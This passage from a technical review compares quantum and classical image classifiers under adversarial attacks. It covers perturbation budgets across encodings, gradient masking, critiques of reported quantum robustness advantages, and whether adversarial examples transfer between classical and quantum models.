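A test by Catak, Seo and Cali has a similar limitation. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* describes the test as covering both the inputs and the states of a two-qubit classifier trained on synthetic data. The main result it reports is that gradient attacks on the inputs were much more successful than random changes to them. This shows that gradients help an attacker, but it doesn't show whether access to the state helps.

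In *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers*, Georgiou, Thomas and colleagues (2025) compare state-level and data-level attacks mathematically. They ask how many examples a model trained on attacked inputs (adversarial training) needs before its robustness carries over to new inputs. Their upper bound on the error contains an extra term for the attack. For state-level attacks, this term grows at least in proportion to the number of amplitudes, which is 2ⁿ for n qubits. For data-level attacks on angle encoding, they report that it vanishes as the number of features grows. If so, defending against state-level attacks could take far more training data than defending against data-level ones.

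But the second calculation is wrong. It implies that changing d features by up to ε moves the state by at most an amount of order εᵈ. For ten features and a change of 0.1, that would be about one ten-billionth. Yet changing a single feature by 0.1 moves its qubit, and therefore the whole register, by a trace distance of 0.10. With the correct distance, the term for data-level attacks also grows exponentially, and the contrast between the two attackers disappears.

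In simulations with 20 training examples, Georgiou and colleagues found that the extra error from data-level attacks on angle encoding shrank as they added features. That result now needs another explanation. They also trained a three-qubit model against a state-level version of FGSM, but with far smaller perturbations, so those results aren't comparable with the data-level ones.

### Putting pixels and states on one scale

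A limit of 0.1 per pixel and a limit of 0.1 in trace distance apply to different quantities. To compare the two kinds of attack, one can calculate the largest trace distance the state can move under the pixel limit and give the state-level attacker the same distance.

A 256-pixel image with 10% white pixels and 90% black has a pixel vector of length √25.6, or 5.06, before amplitude encoding normalizes it. Changing every pixel by 0.1 produces a perturbation of length 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, and dividing that by 5.06 gives a trace distance of 0.316. An attacker can reach this value by raising every black pixel to 0.1 and lowering every white one to 0.9.

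A state-level attacker with the same trace distance can use the rotation described earlier to change the label of any image whose class probability is at most 0.8. The pixel attacker can do the same only if that rotation produces a valid image. For a rough estimate, suppose the most damaging direction is random. Half of its squared length then lies in imaginary parts, which pixel changes cannot produce. Half of the rest has the wrong sign, because black pixels can only become brighter and white ones only darker. A quarter of the squared length remains, so at the same small trace distance the pixel attacker can change the score by about half as much.

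Under the same assumption, the gap is much wider for angle encoding. Ten features control only ten of the 2,046 independent directions in which a ten-qubit state can move, so the pixel attacker achieves about √(10/2046), or 7%, of the state-level effect. This share falls exponentially with the number of qubits. The true gap is probably smaller in both cases, because training makes a classifier sensitive to differences between real images. Only an experiment that optimises both attacks on the same model could measure it.

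Setting separate limits for the two attacks can reverse which one looks stronger. With 256 pixels in angle encoding, a change of 0.1 per pixel can move the state by a trace distance of more than 0.99. A state-level attacker limited to a trace distance of 0.1 would look weak by comparison, but only because the two limits are in different units.

Even the pixel limits in different papers must be converted before they can be compared. Lu and colleagues add their steps to the amplitudes of the normalised state. For the image above, a step of 0.03 in amplitude equals a change of about 0.15 in brightness, or nearly 40 levels of an 8-bit image.

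### Who could alter the state

Anil and colleagues point out that an attacker may have no access to encoded images. Whoever runs the state-preparation step has access, but could also replace the image. As with attacks on the circuit, altering the state is worthwhile mainly if it is harder to detect than replacing the image, for example if the customer checks a record of the submitted image but cannot inspect the state. Even then, the attacker has little reason to keep the change small unless someone tests the states.

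An attacker who intercepts states on a quantum link between two devices might not know what those states are. Tailoring an attack to a state requires knowing it, and measuring the state to find out disturbs it. The attacker could measure some of the copies sent for repeated shots, but the number of copies needed to reconstruct a general state grows exponentially with the number of qubits. The attacker can avoid this problem by applying a universal operation, which is the same for every input, or by replacing the incoming states with others that reliably receive the desired label.

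The receiver can make both options risky by mixing in known test states. If an attack leaves each test state with a fidelity of 0.90, one check against the expected state has a 10% chance of detecting it, and 50 checks have a 99.5% chance. To stay hidden, the attacker must make a much smaller change or find out which states are tests. Small state-level attacks matter most in this situation, which is also where the universal attacks on digits failed.

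With a quantum sensor, the attacker may be unable to replace the state. But someone who can apply a weak magnetic field near the device, for instance, might rotate its qubits slightly without controlling anything else. This resembles putting a sticker on a traffic sign, since the attacker influences the physical source of the data rather than the computer. Of the attacks described here, the rotations that Ren and colleagues applied before the qubits interacted are the most similar to this one. However, they used gradients from the classifier to choose a separate angle for every rotation, whereas a magnetic field would affect many qubits in much the same way.

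## How quantum and classical models compare under direct gradient attacks

In the most direct comparison, an attacker with full knowledge of a quantum and a classical model runs FGSM or PGD on both with the same limit ε to see which fails first. Published results conflict, and Razavi-Far and colleagues note that classical attacks work better on some quantum architectures and encodings than on others. One reason is that the encoding affects how far the same ε can move the quantum state.

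### How far a change in the data moves the state

With amplitude encoding, the trace distance is at most the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the input. Changing all N features by ε gives a perturbation of length ε√N. The input's length is r√N, where r is the root-mean-square size of its features, so

T ≤ ε/r

The number of features cancels out, and only the size of ε relative to a typical feature matters.

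With angle encoding, the number of features does matter. The gates in Nowmi and colleagues' circuits turn a feature x into the amplitudes cos(x/2) and sin(x/2), so a change in x moves the qubit about half as far as in the version described earlier. If each of n features changes by ε, the trace distance is therefore

T = √(1 − cos²ⁿ(ε/2))

A change of 0.1 in every angle gives 0.05 for one qubit, 0.15 for nine and 0.93 for 784.

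With re-uploading, the limits for the separate uploads add up. With nine features and ε = 0.01, the trace distance is at most 0.015 after one upload, 0.03 after two and 0.68 after 50. *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus, 2024) uses a related bound that also adds a term for every encoding gate.

### The results of Nowmi and colleagues

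Nowmi and colleagues attacked their nine-qubit models and a classical network in noiseless simulations. The table gives relative accuracy (accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without attack), with absolute accuracy under attack in brackets. Both quantum models have two layers.

| Data and attack | Classical network | Angle encoding | Amplitude encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | (97%) | (66%) | (51%) |
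| Digits, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.98 (95%) | 0.49 (32%) | 0.30 (15%) |
| Digits, PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.09 (9%) | 0.04 (3%) | 0.03 (2%) |
| Malware, no attack | (96%) | (50%) | (40%) |
| Malware, FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.97 (93%) | 0.39 (19%) | 0.34 (14%) |
| Malware, FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 0.30 (29%) | 0.32 (16%) | 0.02 (1%) |
| Malware, PGD, ε = 0.10 | 0.10 (10%) | 0.31 (15%) | 0.01 (under 1%) |
| Malware, PGD, ε = 0.15 | 0.02 (2%) | 0.26 (13%) | 0.00 (0%) |

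At ε = 0.01, the quantum models lose between 50% and 70% of their accuracy, while the classical network is barely affected. At larger values of ε on the malware data, the angle-encoded model keeps a larger share of its accuracy than the classical network. This reversal does not occur on the digit data.

Part of the reversal comes from comparing relative rather than absolute accuracy. Under FGSM at ε = 0.10, the angle-encoded model is slightly ahead in relative accuracy but labels only 16% of the malware correctly, compared with 29% for the classical network. At ε = 0.15, the 50-layer angle-encoded model also leads in relative accuracy, 0.15 to 0.13, but its absolute accuracy is about 5%, compared with 12% for the classical network. Under PGD, the two-layer model leads in both relative and absolute accuracy.

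### Whether the encodings explain these results

Nowmi and colleagues believe amplitude encoding is weak because the attacks move the quantum state a long way. That explanation depends on the scale of the features, which the paper does not give. If the 512 compressed features form a vector of length one, the trace distance between the original and perturbed states can reach 0.23 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.10, the perturbation can be more than twice as long as the input, so the attacker can replace the data entirely. But if each feature has a typical size of 1, the trace distance can reach only 0.01 and 0.10 at those two values of ε, and the explanation fails.

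They also argue that loading the data only once gives the attacker a fixed entry point that later layers cannot correct. This is consistent with the effect of depth, since gates after the encoding cannot change the trace distance between the clean and perturbed states. On digits at ε = 0.01, FGSM left amplitude-encoded models with a relative accuracy of 0.30 at both two and 50 layers. However, the argument does not explain why the quantum model does worse than the classical one, which also receives its input once.

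Angle-encoded models became more fragile with more layers. As depth increased from two to 50 layers, their relative accuracy under the same attack fell from 0.49 to 0.35 on digits and from 0.39 to 0.16 on malware. Nowmi and colleagues attribute this to excessive entanglement, which they think had already damaged the deeper model before any attack. That is plausible for malware, where clean accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. On digits, however, relative accuracy fell even though clean accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. The accumulation of uploads predicts a decline on both datasets.

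They attribute the reversal to angle encoding, which keeps each feature on its own qubit and so limits interference between features. But the digit models used the same encoding and showed no reversal, so at least part of the cause must be the data or how the experiment handled the data.

If ε applies directly to the angles, the attack that halved the two-layer digit model's accuracy moved the state very little, by a trace distance of at most 0.03. When labels are read from 100 shots, the attack could then change the probability of any label by at most 0.29. Many of the attacked inputs must therefore have been so close to a boundary that 100 shots could not have classified them reliably even before the attack.

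### Unequal inputs and unequal budgets

The quantum models received 9 or 512 principal components, while the classical network received all the original features. Nowmi and colleagues attribute most of the gap in clean accuracy to this compression. The compression also changes what the attacker can do.

Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.28, while changing nine principal components by 0.01 gives one of length 0.03. Principal components are perpendicular directions in pixel space, so the two lengths are directly comparable if the components were not rescaled. If so, the angle-encoded model lost half its accuracy to a perturbation about a ninth as long as the one the classical network withstood. An attacker who could change every pixel by 0.01 could shift a single component by up to 0.28, which would probably lower the quantum model's accuracy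 further.

At larger limits, compression may protect the quantum model, because an attacker can change only nine numbers instead of all the original features and so has fewer small changes to add up. A classical network trained on the same nine components might therefore also hold up better at ε = 0.10, but Nowmi and colleagues did not test one.

Low clean accuracy also makes the comparison harder. A model that gives every input the same label has a relative accuracy of 1 under any attack, because no perturbation can change its output. The two-layer malware model is less extreme, but it still labels only 15% of all inputs correctly under PGD at ε = 0.10. If the 23 malware families were equally common, those correctly labeled inputs could all come from three or four families that lie far from the rest.

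### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where inputs that fool the model exist nearby but the attacker does not find them because the model's gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence (2026)* lists random components, numerical instability and operations without usable gradients as causes, and warns that masking hides a weakness without removing it. Of nine defences for classical models presented at a leading conference in 2018, seven relied on masked gradients, and a later team broke six of them completely and the seventh partially, as Azimi, Prakash and colleagues (2026) recount in *QShield*.

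Quantum models can mask gradients in several ways. Gong and colleagues do this deliberately with randomised encodings, and noise on a processor can make gradients too small to measure with a reasonable number of shots. In a noiseless simulator, though, shrinking all gradients equally does not protect a model from FGSM or PGD, because these attacks use only the sign of each gradient.

Repeated uploads also make the gradient less useful to the attacker. When a circuit encodes a feature L times, its measured averages are sums of waves in that feature, with frequencies up to L. The shortest wavelength is 2π/L, which is about 3.1 for two uploads and 0.13 for 50. An FGSM step of 0.15 can therefore skip an entire wave in the 50-layer model, so the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to the model's output after the step.

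The malware results fit this explanation. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.15, the 50-layer model's relative accuracy under FGSM fell only from 0.16 to 0.15. Under PGD, which takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one, it fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The deep model's apparent advantage under FGSM therefore arose because the one-step attack failed.

For the two-layer model, gradient masking is possible but less likely. FGSM and PGD did almost equal damage, leaving accuracy at 0.32 and 0.31 at ε = 0.10. A nearly linear loss surface would produce this result, and one would expect such a surface with such long waves, but PGD could also have become stuck. An attack that uses no gradients would help settle the question, as would raising ε until accuracy reaches zero. *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection (2026)* offers one such check for a different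 model, where direct FGSM did more damage than examples made on a classical network, as expected when gradients are not masked.

### The 64-fold advantage on a quantum processor

Zhang and colleagues report that their 20-qubit classifier of handwritten letters had a robustness score over 64 times that of a classical network. They attribute the difference to hardware noise, which weakens the model's response to every change in the input and naturally masks its gradients.

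The score exaggerates the difference between the models. It is the average of 1/(1 + e^S) over the inputs, where S measures how quickly an attack changes the model's output on a logarithmic scale. The quantum model scored 0.0089, so the classical network scored at most about 0.00014. If all inputs were equally sensitive, these scores would correspond to S values of about 4.7 and 8.9, which differ by less than a factor of two.

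The evidence that noise caused the difference is also weak. Zhang and colleagues compare noiseless simulations of small quantum models, which scored between 0.04 and 0.105, with a hardware model that scored about 0.33 after adversarial training. With ordinary training, the hardware model scored 0.0089, lower than all of the noiseless simulations. A classical network scored 0.075 in the simulations, more than 500 times what a network of the same size scored in the main comparison, so the measure evidently depends heavily on the details of training and attack. The main comparison also used images of 15 by 15 pixels for the quantum model and 9 by 9 for the classical network.

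Even if noise lowers the score's sensitivity, it doesn't necessarily prevent any misclassifications. In Zhang and colleagues' noise model, every measured average shrinks towards zero by the same factor, and zero is the threshold between the two letters. An average that the attack has pushed below zero therefore stays there. This noise makes the label harder to read but doesn't change which inputs fool the model.

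### Hybrid models for medical and other images

Many newer comparisons use hybrid models, in which a classical network does most of the processing and a small quantum circuit contributes to the prediction. Systematic robustness tests of such models are still uncommon in medical imaging, according to *Feature-Adaptive Fusion in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Robust Biomedical Image Classification (2026)*, which studies corrupted images rather than attacks.

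Azimi and colleagues ran the most careful test. They added a quantum circuit to ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and trained the resulting hybrids on digits, everyday photographs and abdominal CT slices showing 11 organs. Under standard attacks, the hybrids beat the plain network in 94 of 96 comparisons.

They then designed 30 attacks around the way the hybrid works. On digits, the hybrids' average lead in accuracy was about 11 percentage points under a ten-step attack, but counting only the worst result for each image reduced it to 2.7 points. On CT slices, the lead shrank from about 8 points to 3.6. The hybrid also added random noise to its input images, and a plain network trained with the same noise was about equally robust, so the remaining advantage did not come from the quantum circuit.

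A mathematical analysis by Azimi and colleagues explains why the circuit contributed so little. The circuit rotated each qubit separately and then applied only gates that rearrange the basis states, along with simulated noise. They proved that measuring such a circuit gives the same statistics as processing ordinary random bits with fixed rules, however much entanglement the gates create. The model also scrambled the data with a new random rotation on every run, so the circuit's output had essentially the same distribution for every image.

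A second design, which avoids both problems, attaches a six-qubit re-uploading circuit to an adversarially trained network. Under attack, the quantum version and the classical alternatives were all within 0.9 points of one another. Training had reduced the circuit's contribution almost to zero, so the result is weak evidence of what a quantum component could do if the model relied on it. For comparison, adversarial training of the plain network on CT slices put it almost 38 points ahead of the first hybrid.

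### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several other teams report a quantum advantage, but their tests don't rule out classical explanations. *Towards Quantum Enhanced Adversarial Robustness with Rydberg Reservoir Learning (2025)* tested models that pass data through a fixed quantum system and train only the readout. These models withstood FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack better than their classical counterparts at perturbation limits (ε) of up to 0.1. *Differentiable Architecture Search for Adversarially Robust Quantum Computer Vision (2026)* found that classical image networks were more accurate on clean data but more sensitive to four gradient attacks at ε = 0.3. That limit is common for digits but almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. If a model still performs well on such photographs at this limit, researchers should first check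 for gradient masking.

*QUPID (2026)*, a study of anomaly detection in power grids, compares a quantum model containing both quantum and classical noise with classical controls trained at several noise levels. Under FGSM, the quantum model kept about 81% accuracy at ε = 0.05 and 70% at 0.1, which the classical models struggled to match. The study attributes this to the quantum-inspired design, but the models differed in more than their noise, so the comparison does not show whether the circuit caused the advantage.

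Results can also depend on the training run. In *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation (2026)*, a classical network for detecting network intrusions fell from 94.8% to 47.1% accuracy under transferred FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. A noiseless quantum model fell only from 89.5% to 79.0% under PGD, even though PGD on the model itself is normally the stronger attack. But a repeat of the experiment with seven random starting points and a stronger PGD attack brought two quantum models below 50%, one of them to 20%. Adding noise to the circuit prevented these collapses.

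*Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* has no classical model for comparison, but it tested two one-qubit re-uploading classifiers of the digits 0 and 1 that preprocess images differently. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients, and it changed pixel values by 12.6% on average in the example given. In simulation, it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 45% for the classifier fed with principal components, but only from 98% to 90% for the one that processed patches of raw pixels. On the ion trap, the second classifier fell from 92% to 88%. Since both classifiers use one qubit, the way the image enters the circuit probably matters more here than the quantum processing.

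Tran, Luong and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Patches*, trained quantum classifiers on images that random quantum circuits had transformed. At ε = 0.1, this reduced the attack success rate from 89.8% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. But the original model's clean accuracy on this two-class task was 48%, no better than guessing, and the new model's was 45%. On handwritten digits, which the original model classified perfectly, the method lowered clean accuracy to 88% and raised the attack success rate from 22% to 25.4%. Tran and colleagues also report that the new CIFAR-10 model's output changes more slowly with its input, but this can also be true of a model that has learned little.

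### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would give both models the same information. If the quantum model needs compressed data, at least one classical network should receive the same compressed data, while another trained on the full data would show how much compression matters. For both models, the attacker should change the original pixels or features within the same perturbation limit ε and calculate gradients through the compression and the encoding. Gradients through principal component analysis are easy to calculate exactly because it is linear.

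Both models should also have similar clean accuracy. If that is impossible, researchers can compare them on inputs that both classify correctly and report absolute as well as relative accuracy. Any noise added to one model should be added to the other, and the attacker should average over it. Azimi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy under attack between training runs was as high as 4.2 percentage points, so a lead of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that one model is more robust.

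Researchers need attacks strong enough to find a model's errors, which means running PGD with many steps and several starting points, using gradient-free attacks as well, and raising the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero. To credit the quantum circuit with an advantage, they must also replace it with a classical component of similar capacity and check that the trained model uses the circuit.

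The most informative control for the malware reversal would be to train a classical network on the same nine components, stop at about 50% accuracy, and attack both models through the original features. This would require few resources. If the classical network also kept about 31% of its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.10, there would be no reason to credit angle encoding for the reversal.

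## Whether adversarial examples transfer between classical and quantum models

An attacker usually cannot compute the gradients of a quantum classifier in the cloud. A transfer attack instead uses adversarial examples made for a substitute, or surrogate, model. These attacks often work between classical image networks, even when the surrogate and the target have different designs. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether they also work between classical and quantum models, and some regard a quantum model's resistance to them as a new kind of quantum advantage.

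### Partial transfer or partial resistance

Lu and colleagues ran an early test in one direction, from classical to quantum. They trained a convolutional network and a plain feedforward network on handwritten digits, attacked both with three gradient methods, and gave the altered images to an amplitude-encoded quantum classifier. The attacks reduced the accuracy of the classical networks to 1% or less. The quantum classifier, which was 92% accurate on clean images, kept more of its accuracy:

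| Attack | Quantum accuracy, examples from the convolutional network | Quantum accuracy, examples from the feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps of 0.01 | 66.4% | 68.1% |
| 10 steps of 0.06, with momentum | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| One step of 0.3 (FGSM) | 51.6% | 56.8% |

Lu and colleagues highlight the momentum attack on the convolutional network, which lowered the quantum classifier's accuracy by 29.7 percentage points. They describe this drop as roughly the share of examples that transferred. The quantum classifier had labelled only 92% of the images correctly before the attack, so the attack fooled it on at least 32% of that group.

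They found this rate surprisingly high for two such different kinds of model. But the quantum classifier also showed resistance, keeping more than half of its accuracy under attacks that left the classical networks with almost no correct answers. The comparison lacks a control with random pixel changes of the same size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.3 is almost a third of the range from black to white, so some of the accuracy loss may come from general damage to the image rather than from the adversarial pattern.

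### Attacks that transfer in only one direction

West, Erfani and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on larger simulated circuits in *Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (2022). They used amplitude encoding to store 784-pixel images of digits and clothing in ten qubits, and colour photographs with 3,072 values in twelve. Some of the photographs showed ships and trucks, and others showed celebrities, whom the models classified by whether they had black hair. The quantum models had 200 or 500 layers, and the classical models were a convolutional network and ResNet-18.

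The team attacked 250 test images from each dataset with PGD, FGSM and AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks. PGD examples made for the convolutional network also fooled ResNet-18, but the 200-layer quantum model kept reasonable accuracy even at ε above 0.2. Examples made for the 200-layer model fooled both classical networks and the 500-layer quantum model, although transfer between the two quantum models was weaker than between the two classical ones. FGSM and AutoAttack gave similar results.

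West and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the features each kind of model learns. Perturbations for classical networks looked like fine-grained noise, while those for quantum models made recognisable changes, such as filling the gap between two trouser legs, adding sleeves to a T-shirt or lightening a person's hair. On this account, classical networks rely on subtle patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb. Quantum models make little use of these patterns, so classical attacks have little effect on them. Quantum attacks change the large shapes in an image, which every model relies on.

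A perturbation that adds sleeves to a T-shirt brings the image closer to actually belonging to another class, which is a drawback for the attacker. At a large ε, a person might also hesitate over the label. Some of the transfer from quantum to classical models may therefore come from images that have become ambiguous. Having people label the altered images would show how much.

The classical networks were also undefended. West and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples kept high accuracy on clothing images altered to fool the 200-layer quantum model. The quantum model already resisted classical attacks, and adversarial training barely changed how well it did so.

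### A classical control for the re-uploading model

Wendlinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with more types of model and got a different pattern. They used the synthetic images of plus signs, minus signs and T-shapes introduced earlier, and trained four models:

- a quantum model with re-uploading, with eight qubits and 32 layers
- a quantum model with amplitude encoding and the same number of qubits and layers
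- a small convolutional network with 1,024 parameters
- a classical "Fourier network" designed to resemble the re-uploading model

The Fourier network is a useful control because each measured average of a re-uploading circuit is, as noted earlier, a sum of waves in the input:

f(x) = Σ [a_ω cos(ω·x) + b_ω sin(ω·x)]

How the circuit encodes the data determines which frequencies ω can occur, and the trained gates determine the coefficients a and b. With 256 pixels and three uploads, there are on the order of 3²⁵⁶ possible frequencies, a number with more than 120 digits. The Fourier network uses the same formula but keeps only 32 frequencies, which it learns during training, and it runs on an ordinary computer.

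Quantum processing did not by itself block transferred attacks. PGD examples made for the Fourier network with ε = 0.1, tested on 100 images, lowered the re-uploading model's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Examples made for the re-uploading model were less effective against the Fourier network. Attacks also transferred between these two models and the convolutional network. Although the Fourier network used only 32 frequencies, it had learned enough of the same features to serve as a surrogate.

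The amplitude-encoded model was the exception. Adversarial examples made for the other models hardly affected it, which agrees with West and colleagues. But examples made for it also failed against all the other models, which contradicts their finding that quantum attacks fool classical networks.

The perturbation patterns differed too. Turning a T-shape into a plus sign requires adding the missing half of the horizontal bar, and the attacks on all four models did this to some extent. The attacks on the classical models concentrated on that region, while the attack on the amplitude-encoded model spread changes over the whole image. West and colleagues, by contrast, had found meaningful patterns in the quantum attacks and noise in the classical ones. In both studies, attacks with meaningful patterns transferred to other models, but scattered quantum patterns did not. How meaningful the patterns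 are therefore seems to depend on the model and task, not on whether the model is quantum.

### Regularisation and Lipschitz bounds

Wendlinger and colleagues also tested whether smoother models are harder to attack. A Lipschitz bound L limits how quickly a model's output can change:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

For a re-uploading circuit, they use the bound

L = 2‖M‖ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖

where M is the measurement, wⱼ are the trained weights that multiply the data at encoding gate j, and Hⱼ is the operator that generates the gate's rotation. Large weights allow a small change in a pixel to turn a qubit a long way. The remedy is regularisation, which adds the penalty λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖² ‖Hⱼ‖² to the training loss, so that the model uses large weights only when they improve its predictions enough. An amplitude-encoded model has no such weights, so this method does not apply to it.

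| Model | L after 20 passes through the training data | L after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-uploading, λ = 0 | 73.1 | 106.3 |
| Re-uploading, λ = 0.1 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Re-uploading, λ = 0.2 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Fourier network | 25.4 | – |
| Convolutional network | 20.2 | – |

Without regularisation, longer training raised the bound and made the model more vulnerable to direct attacks. Regularisation made the length of training matter much less and made the quantum models more robust to adversarial examples from the Fourier network. The perturbations made for regularised models were also less noisy. However, regularisation reduced accuracy on clean images by an amount that depended on λ.

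These bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about the attacks in the experiment. Changing all 256 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 1.6, so even with L = 11.8 the bound allows a measured average to change by about 19. The average can never change by more than 2. To guarantee a change of less than 0.5, each pixel could change by only about 0.003. The team also used different methods to calculate the bounds for the three types of model, so the small differences between quantum and classical models in the table mean little, and the large drop within the re-uploading models is more informative.

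Wendlinger and colleagues found that regularisation made re-uploading models harder to attack but also more useful to attackers as surrogates. The more strongly they regularised a model, the better the adversarial examples made for it fooled the Fourier network.

### Hybrids that share their trained layer

*RobQuNNs* (El Maouaki, Marchisio and colleagues, 2024) reports strong transfer in both directions for "quanvolutional" networks, hybrids in which a small quantum circuit replaces the filters of a convolutional network. The circuit encodes each two-by-two pixel patch in four qubits, using angle encoding, and the four measured averages form four feature maps. A classical layer then assigns the label.

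One study used FGSM to attack a classical convolutional network and hybrid quantum-classical models with five circuit designs, all classifying handwritten digits. Adversarial examples made for the classical network caused similar losses in all five hybrids. Examples made for the hybrids also fooled the classical network, though it was slightly more robust.

The models had much in common, however. El Maouaki and colleagues trained only the final layer and left the quantum circuits and classical filters fixed. In both kinds of model, this layer received 784 numbers, arranged as four maps of 14 by 14, and had 7,850 trained parameters. The experiment therefore tested transfer between two linear classifiers whose inputs were the same digits processed by different fixed filters.

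One of the five designs also had no entangling gates. Each of its measured averages depends on a single pixel and has the form a·cos x + b·sin x, which is easy to compute classically. This design lost about as much accuracy under transferred attacks as the entangled ones. The study is good evidence that a fixed quantum filter does not protect a classical classifier, but it provides little evidence about models in which the quantum circuit itself is trained.

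### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Several other studies support the finding that classical attacks transfer poorly to amplitude-encoded models. Anil and colleagues reported that universal perturbations made for a classical network did not transfer well to quantum circuits trained on 256-pixel images. In *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection*, a ten-qubit model that labelled about 80% of digits correctly stayed largely stable under FGSM examples from a classical network. *Efficient State Preparation for Quantum Machine Learning* reports that circuits trained and tested on approximately encoded images kept more accuracy under classical attacks than circuits with exact encoding, possibly because the approximation weakens the adversarial pattern.

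The most informative recent result, in *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (Krumtünger, Sevior and Usman, 2026), is an exception. It comes from an amplitude-encoded model that gives the same answer however the image is rotated. The encoder samples the image at points on concentric rings and stores the samples as amplitudes. The model can use only properties that rotation preserves, such as the average brightness of each ring and how brightness varies around it.

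The attacker in this study could not query the quantum model, but had data from the same source and trained four classical surrogates on it. Two surrogates, a linear classifier and a simple neural network, received the same ring samples as the quantum model. The other two, a convolutional network and ResNet-18, received ordinary images. On all five datasets, the surrogates given the ring samples produced stronger attacks, and even the linear classifier's attacks were highly effective.

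Krumtünger and colleagues traced much of this vulnerability to the ring averages. When they trained the quantum model on images with the averages removed, it withstood the attacks much better, but its accuracy on clean images fell, from 84% to 71% for digits. Changing the measurement to ignore the averages also improved robustness, with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The linear classifier relied mainly on the same averages, which explains why its attacks transferred.

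The choice of surrogate matters so much here because changes with opposite signs partly cancel when a ring's samples are averaged. If a ring has eight samples and the attacker changes each by ε, the average moves by ε when all the changes have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.35ε when the signs are random, as in a noisy pattern made for another network.

The comparison between surrogates is not quite fair, though. In one example, the encoder takes 4,096 samples from a 784-pixel image, which means that many samples must come from the same pixels. An attacker who changes the samples rather than the image can alter samples from the same pixel independently. This extra freedom, which requires access to the data after sampling, may explain part of the linear classifier's advantage.

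### Which explanations fit the results

The table puts the results side by side.

| Study | Quantum model | Classical to quantum | Quantum to classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Amplitude encoding, 256 pixels | Accuracy fell by 24 to 40 points | Not tested |
| West and colleagues | Amplitude encoding, 784 or 3,072 values | Largely failed | Succeeded |
| Anil and colleagues | Amplitude encoding, 256 pixels | Transferred poorly | Not tested |
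| Wendlinger and colleagues | Amplitude encoding, 256 pixels | Failed | Failed |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Re-uploading, 256 pixels | Succeeded | Succeeded, less strongly against the Fourier network |
| El Maouaki and colleagues | Fixed quantum filters, trained classical layer | Succeeded | Succeeded, slightly less strongly |
| *A hardware efficient quantum residual neural network without post-selection* | Amplitude encoding, ten qubits | Largely failed | Not tested |
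| Krumtünger and colleagues | Amplitude encoding of ring samples | Succeeded with matching inputs, weaker with ordinary images | Not tested |

Differences in how the quantum models encode data best fit the pattern of classical-to-quantum transfer. Attacks transferred to models that used data re-uploading or fixed quantum filters. They mostly failed or weakened against models that used amplitude encoding, unless the surrogate received the data in the same arrangement as the target.

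The normalisation in amplitude encoding probably doesn't explain poor transfer between classical and quantum models. It removes any change in overall brightness, but very little of a typical attack. If 10% of an image's pixels are white, the rest are black and the attacker shifts every pixel up or down by ε, at most 10% of the perturbation's squared length points along the original image. Normalisation therefore leaves at least about 95% of the perturbation's length intact.

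Classical attacks can move the quantum state considerably, so too small a change in the state does not explain their failure either. For the same image, randomly shifting every pixel up or down by 0.2, while keeping the results between black and white, moves the state by a trace distance of about 0.44. If the model's accuracy survives a shift of this size, most of the movement must be in directions that barely affect its measurement.

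This supports the argument from different features, but the features need not be specifically quantum. Anil and colleagues show that in an amplitude-encoded model, the probability of each class c has the form

P(c) = xᵀ M_c x

where x is the normalised list of pixel values and M_c is a fixed matrix that depends on the trained circuit. The model multiplies pairs of pixels, weights the products and adds them up. A convolutional network applies many non-linear steps to small neighbourhoods of pixels, so it isn't surprising that the two learn different things. Two classical models with equally different designs might also resist each other's attacks.

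The formula also weakens West and colleagues' stronger suggestion that their circuits use "classically intractable features", which classical networks cannot detect and therefore cannot attack. With this encoding, classical computers can compute the features, although they may be unusual for a convolutional network. For a 784-pixel image, each matrix has only 307,720 independent real entries that affect the result, and an ordinary computer can evaluate the formula in well under a second. Larger images do not change this in principle, because the size of the matrix grows with the square of the number of pixels, not exponentially.

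Circuit depth and image size explain less of the resistance to classical attacks. Anil and colleagues saw poor transfer with circuits of 10 to 60 layers, and West and colleagues found that adding layers beyond 200 had little effect on robustness. The resistance appeared with both 256-pixel and 784-pixel images.

The two studies disagree about how well attacks made on amplitude-encoded models transfer to classical networks, and the disagreement is unresolved. They used different images, numbers of layers, classical network sizes and ranges of ε. Wendlinger and colleagues used a tiny convolutional network that was fairly robust even to attacks made for it, while West and colleagues used one with about a million parameters. Running the 200-layer circuit on the synthetic images, or the small convolutional network on the clothing images, would separate the effects of some of these differences.

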